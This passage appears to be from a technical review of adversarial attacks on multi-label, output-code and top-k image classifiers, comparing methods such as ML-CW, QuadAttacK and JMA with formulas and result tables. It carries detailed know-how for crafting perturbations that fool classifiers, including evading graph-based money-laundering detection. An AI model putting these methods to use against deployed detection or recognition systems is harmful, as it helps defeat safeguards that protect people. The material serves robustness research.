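With two flips, ML-DeepFool changed the images more than four times as much as ML-CW and still missed most of its labels. Its treatment of kept labels could explain much of the extra distortion, but not all of it, since ML-DeepFool also changed the images about twice as much with no labels to keep. Tondi and colleagues point to flat gradients as another weakness, because ML-DeepFool works on the scores.

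Song and colleagues do not report how often an attack got every label right, but their error rates set a lower limit. With two flips on VOC 2007, ML-CW left an average of 0.17 wrong labels per image, so at least 83% of the images must have reached the full target, compared with at least 95% on VOC 2012. With 20 flips, ML-CW left about one wrong label per image on VOC 2012 and 11 on VOC 2007. They do not explain this large difference between two similar datasets.

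The results fit the square-root rule for small numbers of labels. In separate tests on 100 images each, ML-CW removed "person" with a change of 1.57 and added "sheep" with a change of 1.93. If the two flips were independent, doing both would take a change of √(1.57² + 1.93²) = 2.49. The measured average for one removal and one addition was 2.45. The close match may be partly luck, since the images and labels differed.

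For 20 flips, the rule predicts changes of 7.7 on VOC 2007 and 7.6 on VOC 2012. ML-CW needed 9.2 and 10.0, even though it missed more than half the labels on VOC 2007. On VOC 2012, ten times as many flips required 17 times the MSE. Conflicts between labels could explain the excess, but so could curved boundaries, an incomplete search or a different mix of easy and hard labels.

The Rank II attack instead tries to score the labels the attacker wants above those the attacker does not want, whether or not the scores cross 0.5. When all 20 labels had to flip, Rank II ordered them almost perfectly with less distortion than ML-CW, but about nine in ten labels stayed on the wrong side of the threshold. It would fool a system that ranks labels but not one that reports every label above 0.5.

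### Limits on the loss and consistency between labels

Zhou and colleagues designed MLA-LP for multi-label classifiers. As Tondi and colleagues describe it, MLA-LP assumes that a small change to the image has a linear effect on the loss. It then uses linear programming to bring the loss below a threshold while keeping the largest change to any pixel as small as possible. It does not limit how many pixels change by that much.

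It matters whether the limit on "the loss" applies to the total or to each label separately. A label's cross-entropy is log 2, or 0.69, when its score is exactly 0.5, so if the total loss is below 0.69, every label must be right. But 20 barely correct labels have a total loss of about 13.9, so a limit on the total either allows mistakes or forces the attacker to make the labels more confident than necessary. A limit on the total would also need no linear program, because the best linear step would move every pixel by the same amount against the sign of the gradient. Tondi and colleagues group MLA-LP with the attacks that use the Jacobian, which suggests that it sets a separate limit for each label.

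They also say that MLA-LP disturbs the other labels and changes the image less than ML-DeepFool does. This would be expected if the limit on the loss lets a kept label stay far from its threshold. But both methods work on the scores and depend on the linear approximation.

That approximation is a problem when many labels have to flip. In *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, van Thiel compares the three attacks on a photograph with 80 possible labels, where the goal was to flip as many as possible. ML-CW flipped 78 labels but left visible artefacts. MLA-LP flipped 12, and "person" stayed at 98% confidence. ML-DeepFool flipped eight and made obvious changes to the image. This is a single example, but van Thiel describes these weaknesses as general.

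*Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) compares nine attacks with a related goal, which is to make the classifier report many labels at once. Only MLA-LP was designed for multi-label classifiers. The other eight, including ML-CW and ML-DeepFool, are adapted from attacks on one-hot classifiers.

Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) instead consider whether the final set of labels makes sense. If an attack removes "dog" from a photograph but adds "leash" and "kennel", a defender could notice the odd combination, and van Thiel cites earlier work that detects attacks this way. According to Tondi and colleagues, Mahmood and Elhamifar's attack searches a graph of label relationships and keeps all predicted labels consistent with one another.

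Consistency may require flipping extra labels, though these flips could add little to the perturbation if related labels have similar gradients, as in the chair and table example. The approach suits an attacker who targets only a few labels and can let the others change as consistency requires. It is less suitable when every label has an arbitrary target, because those targets may be inconsistent from the start. That may help explain why SemA-ML, the semantic attack in the JMA tests, did so badly on random targets.

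### Spending a limited budget

An attacker who only wants to do damage does not need to meet every condition, so the best strategy is to use the available distortion on the labels that are easiest to flip. Suppose 80 independent labels each take a change of length m to flip, and the attacker's total distortion is limited to length 8m. Concentrating on 64 labels flips all 64, while spreading the distortion evenly over all 80 moves each label 89% of the way to its threshold and flips none.

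Van Thiel found a milder form of this waste on a real classifier. When an attack tried to flip all 80 labels with a small limit on each pixel, 14 of them ended with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, just short of the threshold. Some labels were also easier to flip than others. For three of four combinations of classifier and dataset, the attack's success in adding an absent label correlated with that label's original score, with coefficients from 0.72 to 0.76. The fourth showed no relationship, perhaps because its scores for absent labels were all very low.

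Van Thiel's two attacks use these differences. CLASS selects a subset of labels that are easy to flip and tend to move together. SLAM keeps all the labels but reshapes the loss to prioritize those it can flip. Compared with the attack that targeted every label equally, CLASS flipped up to 131% more labels and SLAM up to 61% more.

Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues use a similar idea for graph networks, which classify the nodes or edges of a network. Their paper, *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026), studies an attacker who hides money laundering by redirecting payments between accounts. Existing attack losses assumed that each node belongs to exactly one class, so they had no direct meaning for nodes with several labels. The new loss is the average over all nodes and labels of

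σ(s · z)

where σ is the logistic function, z is the label's logit and s is +1 if the label is truly present and −1 if it is absent. The attack lowers this average. The slope is 0.25 at a logit of 0, about 0.045 at 3 and about 0.0025 at 6, so the attack concentrates on labels near their thresholds.

In their synthetic test, each of 8,192 nodes had 11 labels for patterns such as receiving many payments or lying on a cycle of six payments. The attacker could change the recipients of 10% of the payments. The area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the labels, fell from 99% to 80%. For cycles of five and six payments, it fell from nearly perfect to below 60%.

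The labels for sending many payments hardly changed, because redirecting a payment does not change who sent it. An attacker who also had to flip those labels would probably fail, whichever loss they used. The new loss would also be a poor choice for a full target on an image classifier, because it gives the least weight to the confident labels that need to change the most.

### One patch for every label

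*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) provides evidence from the defender's side that attacking many labels jointly is harder than attacking each one separately. The attacker can replace one small region of an image with anything. PatchDEMUX treats each label as its own yes-or-no classifier and applies an existing defence to each. It can certify some labels, meaning it can prove that no patch anywhere in the image can change the answer.

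The simplest certificate checks each label separately and counts it as lost if a patch at any location could threaten it. In effect, this lets the attacker use a different location for every label, but a single patch has only one location. Suppose the labels "dog" and "bicycle" are vulnerable in the bottom left corner and "people" is vulnerable only near the top. The certificate counts all three as lost, although one patch can remove at most two of them.

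The improved certificate counts the vulnerable labels at each location and assumes the attacker picks the location where the most labels are vulnerable. Jacob and colleagues tested it on about 41,000 MS-COCO photographs with 80 labels, using patches that covered about 2% of the image. Certified average precision, another summary of the precision-recall curve, rose from 41.8% to 44.9%, and certified precision at 50% certified recall rose from 51.0% to 56.0%.

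These figures are guaranteed minimums, not measurements of an actual attack. They could understate the defender's advantage, because the improved certificate accounts only for the patch's location. It assumes that one pattern can fool every label vulnerable there, but each label might require a different pattern.

### Choosing the top k classes

A one-hot classifier also ranks all its classes, and many systems use more than the top one. A successful targeted attack may leave the rest of the ranking almost untouched. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (Zhang and Wu, 2019) measured the true class's rank after Carlini-Wagner attacks on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet classes. With 30 steps for each of nine weights, the true class had an average rank of 20.4 and was still in the top five for 50.5% of the images. With 1,000 steps for each weight, these figures were 2.6 and 87.0%.

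The longer search also reduced the average length of the change from 1.27 to 0.52. This agrees with the geometry, since the smallest change ties the target with the highest-scoring other classes. The closer an attack gets to that minimum, the more likely the true class is to remain near the top.

Zhang and Wu therefore proposed the ordered top-k attack, in which the attacker names k classes and their order. With targets t₁ to t_k, the conditions are

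z_t₁ > z_t₂ > … > z_t_k > z_j for every other class j

With 1,000 classes, there are 999 inequalities for any k. An ordinary targeted attack also has 999, one for each other class, but raising the target's logit helps with all of them. With 20 targets, the attacker usually has to raise many logits and also put them in the right order.

How quickly the cost grows depends on how many classes are in the way. Suppose that m other classes all lead the k targets by g, and that the gradients are orthogonal with length a. The shortest change that brings them all to a tie has length

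(g/a) · √(km / (k + m))

If only one class is ahead of the targets, the length of the change needed barely depends on k, the number of targets, because lowering that class helps every target. With 100 classes ahead, choosing 20 targets takes a change 4.1 times as long as choosing one, close to the √20 ≈ 4.5 that the multi-label rule would give. Targets drawn at random from 1,000 classes will usually have many other classes ahead of them.

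Other attacks change the top k labels without specifying a full order. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) removes the true class from the top k. For each of the k largest logits, it computes the direction that closes the gap with the true class, then scales these directions to the same length and adds them. *TkML-AP* (2021) attacks multi-label systems that report the k highest-scoring labels, so the attacker has to change the ranking rather than push scores across fixed thresholds.

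### Three ways to enforce an order

Zhang and Wu's modified Carlini-Wagner attack sums one hinge term per target. The term for t_i is positive if any class that should rank below t_i has a larger logit. With a single target (k = 1), the sum is the original Carlini-Wagner objective.

*QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) shows how this sum can waste steps. Suppose the attacker wants the top three of five classes to be 2, 3, 1, in that order, and the current ranking is 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three targets are already in the right relative order. The gradient pushes class 4 down and all three targets up, but no term preserves the targets' order, so the next step may produce 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. The hinge terms would then correct the order, but the attack would have wasted a step.

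Zhang and Wu's preferred method, adversarial distillation, sets a target for the whole probability distribution. It gives the first target class a logit of 10, lowers each later target by 0.3, and sets the other classes' logits either near zero or according to how similar their names are to the targets' names. It minimises the difference between the network's probabilities and this distribution. For five targets among 1,000 classes, with the other logits near zero, the desired probabilities are about 33%, 24%, 18%, 13% and 10%. The attacker needs only the order of the targets, so this goal is stricter than necessary.

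QuadAttacK uses the ranking inequalities directly as constraints. Because the network's last layer is linear, the required order of the logits sets linear constraints on the features that enter that layer. At each step, the attack solves a quadratic program for the nearest features that satisfy all these constraints with a small margin. It then takes a gradient step that moves the image's features towards that solution while limiting the change to the image. However, the nearest point in feature space may not be the easiest one to reach by changing pixels.

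### Success and distortion as the list grows

Paniagua and colleagues tested the three methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, with five random lists of targets for each image and each k. The table gives the average success rate on ResNet-50, followed by the average Euclidean length of the successful changes. The search column gives the number of weights tried and the number of steps for each.

| k | Search | Modified Carlini-Wagner | Adversarial distillation | QuadAttacK |
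|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 30 | 99.8%, 1.53 | 99.9%, 1.48 | 99.9%, 1.44 |
| 5 | 9 × 30 | 42.2%, 3.35 | 95.0%, 1.93 | 99.5%, 1.61 |
| 10 | 9 × 60 | 0% | 20.2%, 4.53 | 99.9%, 1.94 |
| 15 | 1 × 60 | 0% | 0% | 94.0%, 6.44 |
| 20 | 1 × 60 | 0% | 0% | 25.5%, 7.74 |

Every row uses the same network and one-hot encoding. The three methods were nearly equal with one target, but the modified Carlini-Wagner attack never succeeded with ten, although it had 18 times as many steps in total. So the number of outputs an attacker has to move depends on the goal as well as the encoding.

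The severity of the failure varied by network. On DenseNet-121, the modified Carlini-Wagner attack reached 44.7% with ten targets and the same search. The next table shows QuadAttacK's results on four networks with one weight and 60 steps. ViT-B and DEiT-S are vision transformers, and the other two are convolutional networks.

| k | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DEiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
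| 10 | 99.8%, 5.06 | 99.6%, 4.63 | 84.8%, 5.08 | 97.8%, 3.76 |
| 15 | 94.0%, 6.44 | 98.5%, 6.18 | 70.6%, 6.28 | 93.1%, 5.55 |
| 20 | 25.5%, 7.74 | 91.8%, 7.80 | 59.6%, 8.65 | 75.0%, 7.04 |

Doubling the list from 10 to 20 classes made the successful changes 1.5 to 1.9 times as long, somewhat more than the factor of 1.41 predicted by the square-root rule. The true increase may be larger, since the averages leave out failed attacks and more attacks failed at k = 20.

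But the lengths depend heavily on the search. With ten targets on ResNet-50, trying nine weights instead of one reduced QuadAttacK's average length from 5.06 to 1.94. Much of the distortion at 15 and 20 targets could therefore come from the short search rather than the goal. The amount of search also affects comparisons between methods. In Zhang and Wu's single-target tests, adversarial distillation's changes were 45% shorter than Carlini-Wagner's with 30 steps per weight, but only 9% shorter with 1,000.

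QuadAttacK is slow because it solves a quadratic program at every step. On ResNet-50, it completed about 2.5 steps per second, compared with 32 for adversarial distillation. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of steps therefore gave QuadAttacK far more computing time, and the tables do not show how the older methods would have done with the same time.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) describes RisingAttacK, a later attack that works with pixels instead of features. It uses the Jacobian to predict how each logit responds to changes in the image, then solves for a small change that satisfies the ranking. To keep the problem manageable, it retains the targets and some of the other logits and combines the rest into a single term, which reduces 1,000 outputs to about 100 for 20 targets. The attack first looks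 for any image with the right ranking, starting each step from the current image. It then looks for a smaller change by measuring distance from the original image.

Paniagua and colleagues tested RisingAttacK with up to 30 targets on four networks. The attack consistently beat QuadAttacK on a score that combines success with three measures of distortion. Like RisingAttacK, JMA uses the Jacobian to solve for a small change in the pixels, but its conditions come from codewords or labels instead of a ranking.

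## Computing the cheapest joint change of all outputs

An attack that moves all the outputs together must set a final value for each one. LOTS copies these values from the outputs for real examples of the target. JMA calculates which acceptable outputs require the smallest change to the image.

### Copying the outputs of real examples

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, designed LOTS for face recognition. Many such systems have no output for each person. They store an average feature vector for each person, taken from a late layer of a network, and compare it with the features of a new photograph. Since there is no class score to raise, the attacker chooses a whole vector t to imitate and minimises

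½‖t − f(x)‖²

where f(x) holds the features of the current image. The attack works the same way if f(x) holds the logits.

At each step, LOTS follows the gradient, scaled so that the most affected pixel changes by one level on the 0-to-255 scale. It stops when the system gives the answer the attacker wants, or after 500 steps in the tests by Rozsa and colleagues. They started from photographs of 12 people and tried to pass each person off as about 2,600 others. LOTS succeeded for about 98% of the targets on a network that classified faces directly, and for all of them on systems that compared features.

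The choice of t matters most when the decoder uses every output. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) tried two kinds of target on an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes. The first had a logit of 100 for the target class and −100 for all the others. The second was the average logit vector of correctly classified training images from the target class. They attacked 12 images and aimed each at nearly every class. With an ordinary softmax layer, attacks using the first kind of target reached at least 99% of the classes from every image, and attacks using the second reached at least 95%.

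They then replaced the softmax with Openmax, a layer that compares the whole logit vector with the average for each class and can label an input "unknown". With the artificial target, the attack now reached only 64.5% to 91.0% of the classes, depending on the image, while with the average logits as the target it still reached 94.7% to 100%. So besides moving every logit, the attack had to move them towards values that Openmax would accept.

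The average logits of a class are realistic, but they are only one point in its decision region, and reaching another point in that region may take a much smaller change to the image. If the outputs were linear in the pixels, every image that LOTS passed through would be the closest one to the original with those outputs, because each step is a weighted sum of the output gradients. Any unnecessary change would then come entirely from the choice of target outputs. Stopping as soon as the attack succeeds limits this unnecessary change but does not eliminate it.

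LOTS also needs examples of the target. For a multi-label classifier, the attacker may want a set of labels that no available image has. Even when examples exist, Tondi and colleagues point out that they may have little in common. For example, a crowded street and a football match can both have the single label "person". The average of their logits may not resemble the logits of any real image.

### The shortest change that produces given outputs

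JMA stands for Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack. Its derivation starts with a simpler problem, in which the attacker has already chosen how far each output should move. Write d for this list of movements, the displacement. Under the first-order approximation, the change to the image has to satisfy

Jδ = d

An image has far more pixels than the network has outputs, so many different changes satisfy this equation. The shortest is a weighted sum of the output gradients, because any part of δ at right angles to all the gradients adds length without moving any output. So δ = Jᵀw for some list of weights w, and the equation becomes JJᵀw = d. If no gradient is a combination of the others, it has one solution, which gives

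δ*(d) = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d

‖δ*(d)‖² = dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d

The paper's proof assumes that JᵀJ is positive definite, which is impossible when there are more inputs than outputs, but the formula is correct.

The matrix JJᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of output gradients. Its inverse determines how large an input change each output displacement d requires, based on how the outputs tend to move together. Statisticians call the square root of dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d a Mahalanobis distance.

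In this example, two outputs have gradients of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 between them. The table gives the size of the smallest input change that raises the first output by 1 while the second moves by various amounts.

| First output | Second output | Squared length of δ* | Length of δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| +1 | +1 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| +1 | +0.5 | 1.84 | 1.36 |
| +1 | 0 | 5.26 | 2.29 |
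| +1 | −1 | 20.00 | 4.47 |

Holding the second output still takes a larger input change than letting it rise. Moving the outputs apart takes an input change more than four times as long as moving them up together, although the two displacements have the same length in output space.

### Finding the cheapest point in the target region

The attacker can aim for any outputs that the classifier decodes as the target. Suppose the two outputs above are the logits of two labels and start at −1 and 0.5, and the attacker wants both labels present. The nearest outputs that achieve this raise the first logit to 0 and leave the second alone, which requires an image change of squared length 5.26. If the second logit also rises, to 1.4, the squared length falls to 1. An attack that looked for the nearest outputs would make an image change 2.3 times as large in length as necessary.

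JMA therefore searches the whole target region for the displacement with the smallest input cost. For codewords of equal length, the target class t wins if the inner product of its codeword with the outputs is at least as large as every other class's. In terms of the displacement, this requires

(c_i − c_t)ᵀd ≤ (c_t − c_i)ᵀf(x) for every other class i

where c_i is the codeword of class i. The right-hand side is the target's current lead over class i, which is negative if the target is behind. If the rows of a matrix A hold the differences c_i − c_t and a vector b holds the leads, the problem is to

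minimise ½ dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d subject to Ad ≤ b

This is a quadratic program, and Tondi and colleagues solve it through its dual, an equivalent problem with one unknown weight λ_i for each condition. The weights must not be negative, and a condition gets a positive weight only if it holds with equality at the solution. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives d = −JJᵀAᵀλ. Substituting this into the objective leaves the problem

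minimise ½ λᵀ(AJJᵀAᵀ)λ + bᵀλ subject to λ ≥ 0

and the change to the image is

δ* = −JᵀAᵀλ*

The problem no longer contains the inverse, and the only remaining constraint is that the weights are not negative. Solvers for such non-negative least-squares problems are widely available. JMA's solver adjusts one weight at a time and sets it to zero if it would become negative.

Multiplying out the last formula shows how JMA relates to the simpler attacks. If s_i is the inner product of the outputs with class i's codeword, then

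δ* = Σ_{i≠t} λ_i ∇(s_t − s_i)

On a one-hot classifier, s_i is the logit z_i. The cross-entropy gradient is also a weighted sum of these differences, with the softmax scores as weights. A Carlini-Wagner step puts all the weight on the strongest rival. JMA solves for the weights that meet every condition at once with the least change. In the earlier example with logits of 6, 5 and 0 and orthogonal gradients, it would give the two rivals weights of 2.33 and 1.33 and bring all three logits to 3.67 in one step.

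For output codes, Tondi and colleagues apply JMA to the logits, although the decoder compares values after the tanh. The conditions then only approximate the decoder's rule, much like the loss that Tramèr and colleagues used to break the original defence. In the earlier 16-output example, this approximation would make JMA's change only 4% longer than necessary.

For a multi-label classifier, JMA uses the sign condition on each label given earlier. In terms of the displacement, the n conditions are

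t_j d_j ≥ −t_j z_j for every label j

The dual then has n weights instead of 2ⁿ − 1. ML-DeepFool uses the same formula for δ*(d) but fixes d in advance instead of solving for it.

### Repeating the calculation on a real network

If the network were linear and pixel values had no limits, one calculation would give the smallest possible change. JMA repeats the calculation when the first attempt fails:

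1. Compute the outputs and the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Solve for the weights and calculate δ*.
3. Add the whole of δ* and clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1.
4. If the classifier now gives the target, repeatedly halve the interval between the images before and after this jump to find a smaller change that still works, then stop.
5. Otherwise undo the jump, take a step of length ε along δ* and start again.

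A small ε keeps the image where the linear approximation is more accurate but may reach the iteration limit. A large ε moves the image faster but usually changes it more.

The reported iteration count includes six for the halving search, so a count of 6 means the first jump succeeded. On an ECOC classifier for CIFAR-10, the average was 6.10 with ε = 0.5, so the first jump worked on at least 90% of the images. When Tondi and colleagues attacked a multi-label classifier with about two labels to flip, the average was 6.42 with ε = 1, so at least 58% of the first jumps worked. The linear approximation was evidently good enough for many of these attacks.

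In the steps above, the first jump doesn't depend on ε. But according to a footnote in the paper, a small ε can make an attack need more iterations even where a single jump would have been enough. The code may therefore apply ε earlier than the printed algorithm does.

JMA's result is optimal only for the linear model. After each small step, the attack minimises the distance from the current image, not from the original. The halving search can shorten the final jump, but it can't remove earlier steps that went in a poor direction. In its second stage, RisingAttacK addresses this by measuring distance from the original image.

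The printed algorithm also mishandles clipping. Suppose a pixel is 0.95 and δ* would raise it by 0.10. Step 3 clips the result to 1, and step 5 then subtracts the full 0.10, so the pixel ends at 0.90 instead of 0.95. If the code does the same, failed jumps leave unwanted changes at very bright and very dark pixels.

Some attacks fail because the Jacobian loses full rank, meaning that the gradient of one output becomes a linear combination of the others. Tondi and colleagues saw this only occasionally, after many iterations, and they count those cases as failures. If two gradients point in the same direction, for example, no small change can raise one output and lower the other. The dual problem needs no inverse, so a solver could in principle continue when the target does not require such conflicting changes. Other attacks fail because they run out of iterations or time.

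### Success, distortion and speed against output codes

The ECOC tests used the three tasks from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with 200 images per task, random targets and the usual one-hour limit. The table gives the success rate, the PSNR and the average time. For the Carlini-Wagner attack and the attack by Zhang and colleagues, it shows results from the longest search, which used ten values of c and up to 2,000 steps for each.

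| Attack | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMA | 98%, 38.08 dB, 9 s | 100%, 39.39 dB, 3 s | 100%, 23.40 dB, 62 s |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 93%, 37.24 dB, 2,313 s | 99%, 37.27 dB, 2,173 s | 73%, 22.24 dB, 2,755 s |
| Carlini-Wagner on correlations | 31%, 39.77 dB, 1,454 s | 99%, 37.87 dB, 340 s | 52%, 20.59 dB, 841 s |
| ML-CW | 78%, 30.13 dB, 2,973 s | 56.5%, 29.86 dB, 1,409 s | 64%, 18.47 dB, 1,680 s |
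| LOTS | 40%, 39.21 dB, 98 s | 100%, 35.79 dB, 9 s | 78%, 23.66 dB, 600 s |

JMA's ε was 0.1 for traffic signs, 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 for MNIST. The multi-label attack MLA-LP almost never succeeded on any of the three tasks.

The traffic-sign result is the clearest evidence in favor of solving for all the outputs together. With ε = 0.05, JMA matched the 93% success rate of Zhang and colleagues' attack with an MSE about 35% lower, in 18 seconds. Because the success rates are equal, this comparison of distortion is fairer than most, although the two attacks may have failed on different images. Carlini-Wagner's average change was smaller, but that average covers only the 31% of images on which it succeeded. Zhang and colleagues got a 42% success rate with Carlini-Wagner, so the choice of images or the time limit probably affects its success rate too.

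On CIFAR-10, four of the five attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time, so success rates barely distinguish them. JMA's advantages there are speed and smaller changes to the input. The average MSE was 1.4 times JMA's for Carlini-Wagner and 2.3 times for LOTS. The LOTS result fits the geometry, since LOTS can move every output successfully while targeting a point that requires a larger input change than necessary.

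For Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, the paper's text cites a success rate of 49%. That figure comes from the shortest search, with 100 steps for each of five values of c, but longer searches in the same table reached 90%, 96% and 99%. The text also says that Zhang and colleagues' attack reached 99% in 558 seconds, but in the table 558 seconds is the time for a shorter search with 95% success. Tondi and colleagues repeat the 49% in the journal version.

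Like Zhang and colleagues' attack, ML-CW tries to give every output the sign in the target's codeword, but it succeeded less often on all three tasks and changed the images much more. Because the two attacks share this goal, much of the difference must come from how they search.

JMA is fast partly because it needs few iterations, but each iteration takes a lot of computation. Computing the Jacobian takes one backward pass through the network per output, or 32 passes for traffic signs. On that task, JMA used about 24 Jacobians per image, or roughly 770 backward passes, while Zhang and colleagues' attack took at most 20,000 steps. That is at most 26 times as many passes, yet their attack took 246 times as long. Some of the speed difference must therefore come from the software, for example how efficiently each program batches its calculations.

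### Flipping two, five or twenty labels

On VOC2012 photographs, which have 20 possible labels, the results depended heavily on how many labels the attack had to flip. The next table gives the success rate, MSE and average time for each test, all on an Inception v3 network. For the first row, Tondi and colleagues took target label sets from the training data, and these differed from the original labels in 2.1 places on average. For the other rows, they flipped random labels.

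| Labels to flip | JMA | ML-CW |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 on average | 100%, 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, 26 s | 100%, 6.3 × 10⁻⁶, 470 s |
| 5 | 95%, 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, 79 s | 90%, 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, 420 s |
| 20 | 26%, 1.1 × 10⁻³, 1,677 s | 0% |

With about two flips, both attacks always succeeded, and JMA's MSE was about a third of ML-CW's. JMA was also 18 times faster with ε = 0.05, the setting in the table. The paper's figure of 64 times faster comes from ε = 0.5, where JMA's MSE was 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, higher than ML-CW's. Raising ε from 0.05 to 1 multiplied JMA's MSE by 15 without changing the success rate, so its changes are close to the smallest possible only if ε is small enough.

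LOTS succeeded on 66% of the images in this test, MLA-LP on 58% and SemA-ML on 12%. LOTS had an average label success rate of 97.9%, so it often came within one or two labels of the target.

JMA did only slightly better in the five-flip test, succeeding on about ten more of the 200 images with almost the same MSE. With smaller steps, its success rate fell to 82% and then 49% because it had only 200 iterations. Distortion also rose faster than the number of flips. With ε = 0.1, JMA's MSE rose sevenfold from 2.1 to 5 flips, even though the five-flip average excludes the 18% of images on which the attack failed. If the labels were independent with equal margins, the MSE would have risen by a factor of 2.4. Real label sets probably avoid many of the conflicts that random flips create.

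Flipping all 20 labels required far more iterations. JMA succeeded on none of the images with 500 iterations, 3% with 1,000 and 26% with 2,000. With 2,000 iterations, it flipped 68% of the labels on average, compared with at most 9% for ML-CW.

That 9% is hard to reconcile with Song, Jin and colleagues' own 20-flip test, in which ML-CW flipped about 95% of the labels on the same dataset and network design. The two networks were trained differently, and the search settings also differed. Song and colleagues started with a weight of 10⁵ on the label conditions, while Tondi and colleagues started with 0.01 or 0.5. The 9% may therefore reflect a poor search more than a limit of ML-CW's objective.

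JMA's search was inefficient in the 20-flip test. The successful attacks took about 1,480 steps of length 0.5, which would add up to 740 if they all pointed the same way. If the images had the standard size for Inception v3, 299 pixels on each side, the reported MSE corresponds to a total change of only about 17. Steps all at right angles to one another would have given about 19. This suggests that the direction of δ* changed almost completely from one step to the next, so the linear approximation was inaccurate even over a distance of 0.5. Much smaller changes may exist for these targets.

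### Other networks and larger sets of labels

Tondi and colleagues also tested the attacks on several newer networks, trying to flip ten random labels. ViT-B/16 and Swin-B are vision transformers. CLIP+MLP is a small classifier that uses the features of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. MS-COCO has 80 labels and NUS-WIDE has 81. The table gives success rates and MSEs for JMA with ε = 0.1 and for whichever ML-CW setting succeeded most often.

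| Dataset and network | JMA | ML-CW |
|---|---|---|
| VOC2012, ResNet-50 | 94%, 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 59%, 0.11 |
| VOC2012, ViT-B/16 | 100%, 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 74%, 0.056 |
| VOC2012, CLIP+MLP | 100%, 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 74%, 0.056 (doubtful) |
| MS-COCO, Swin-B | 100%, 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0% |
| MS-COCO, CLIP+MLP | 100%, 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 21%, 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| NUS-WIDE, CLIP+MLP | 100%, 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0% |

With ε = 0.5, JMA also reached 100% on ResNet-50. The total number of labels affected the MSE less than the choice of network did. On VOC2012, ViT-B/16 required 28 times the MSE of CLIP+MLP, while flipping ten of the 80 labels in MS-COCO required a lower MSE than many of the attacks on 20 labels. This fits the formula for the size of the input change, which depends on the labels' gradients and margins and not directly on how many labels there are.

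The ML-CW figures need more caution. On VOC2012, the August 2025 preprint reports identical success rates, label success rates, distortions and iteration counts for ViT-B/16 and CLIP+MLP in each of the four settings, and only the times differ. At least one set is almost certainly a copying error, because two such different networks would not produce identical averages. The text of the journal version does not mention the match.

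The figures probably belong to ViT-B/16. In the easier test with target labels from the training data, ML-CW succeeded on 81% of the images with ViT-B/16 but only 14% with CLIP+MLP. A rise from 14% to 74% on a harder task would be very surprising. Attacks that ran for more than an hour were supposed to count as failures, but several of the average times are longer than that, including 6,674 seconds for one ViT-B/16 setting.

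Other results suggest that the ML-CW search was not working properly on these networks. An MSE of 0.11 means a root-mean-square change of about a third of the full pixel range, which would ruin most photographs. On MS-COCO with Swin-B, ML-CW's label success rate was between 0.76 and 0.80. The unmodified images would have scored about 0.87, or slightly less if the network had already predicted some labels incorrectly. Song and colleagues' version keeps the image that meets the most conditions, so its success rate should never finish well below where it started. JMA's advantage over a well-tuned ML-CW is therefore probably smaller than the one in the table.

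LOTS may have had a scaling problem. With target labels from the training data, its average MSE was 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ on Inception v3 but between 0.013 and 0.020 on the three newer VOC2012 networks. LOTS changes the most affected pixel by 1 at each step. That change is tiny on a 0-to-255 scale but covers the whole range on a 0-to-1 scale, so mixing up the two scales could produce distortions this large.

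SemA-ML failed on all the random targets. Random flips can produce inconsistent sets of labels, such as "car" without "vehicle", so Tondi and colleagues also ran two attacks on NUS-WIDE with consistent targets. The first took its targets from the dataset and required 4.4 flips on average. SemA-ML succeeded on 20% of the images and JMA on all of them. The second aimed to remove every label, which required 2.9 flips on average. SemA-ML succeeded on 48% of the images and JMA again on all of them. JMA's MSE was at most a sixth of SemA-ML's in both tests at every ε. Inconsistent targets therefore explain only part of SemA-ML's failure.

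## Higher success and larger distortion on one-hot classifiers

JMA has less of an advantage on a one-hot classifier, where few outputs matter besides those of the target class and the highest-scoring other classes. Tondi and colleagues also tested it on one, a VGG-16 network that classified 99.5% of clean German traffic sign images correctly. They compared JMA with the original Carlini-Wagner attack on 200 images with random targets.

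### The traffic-sign results

The Carlini-Wagner settings are the starting value of c, the number of values tried and the maximum number of steps for each value. JMA ran for at most 200 iterations. The averages cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Setting | Success | MSE | Iterations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JMA | ε = 0.05 | 81% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 50.7 | 7.4 s |
| JMA | ε = 0.1 | 88% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 38.0 | 5.7 s |
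| JMA | ε = 0.2 | 94% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 29.6 | 4.4 s |
| JMA | ε = 0.6 | 98% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 16.2 | 2.5 s |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0001, 5, 100 | 19% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 86.0 | 45 s |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0001, 5, 200 | 33% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 171.9 | 90 s |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.01, 5, 500 | 55% | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 443.2 | 233 s |
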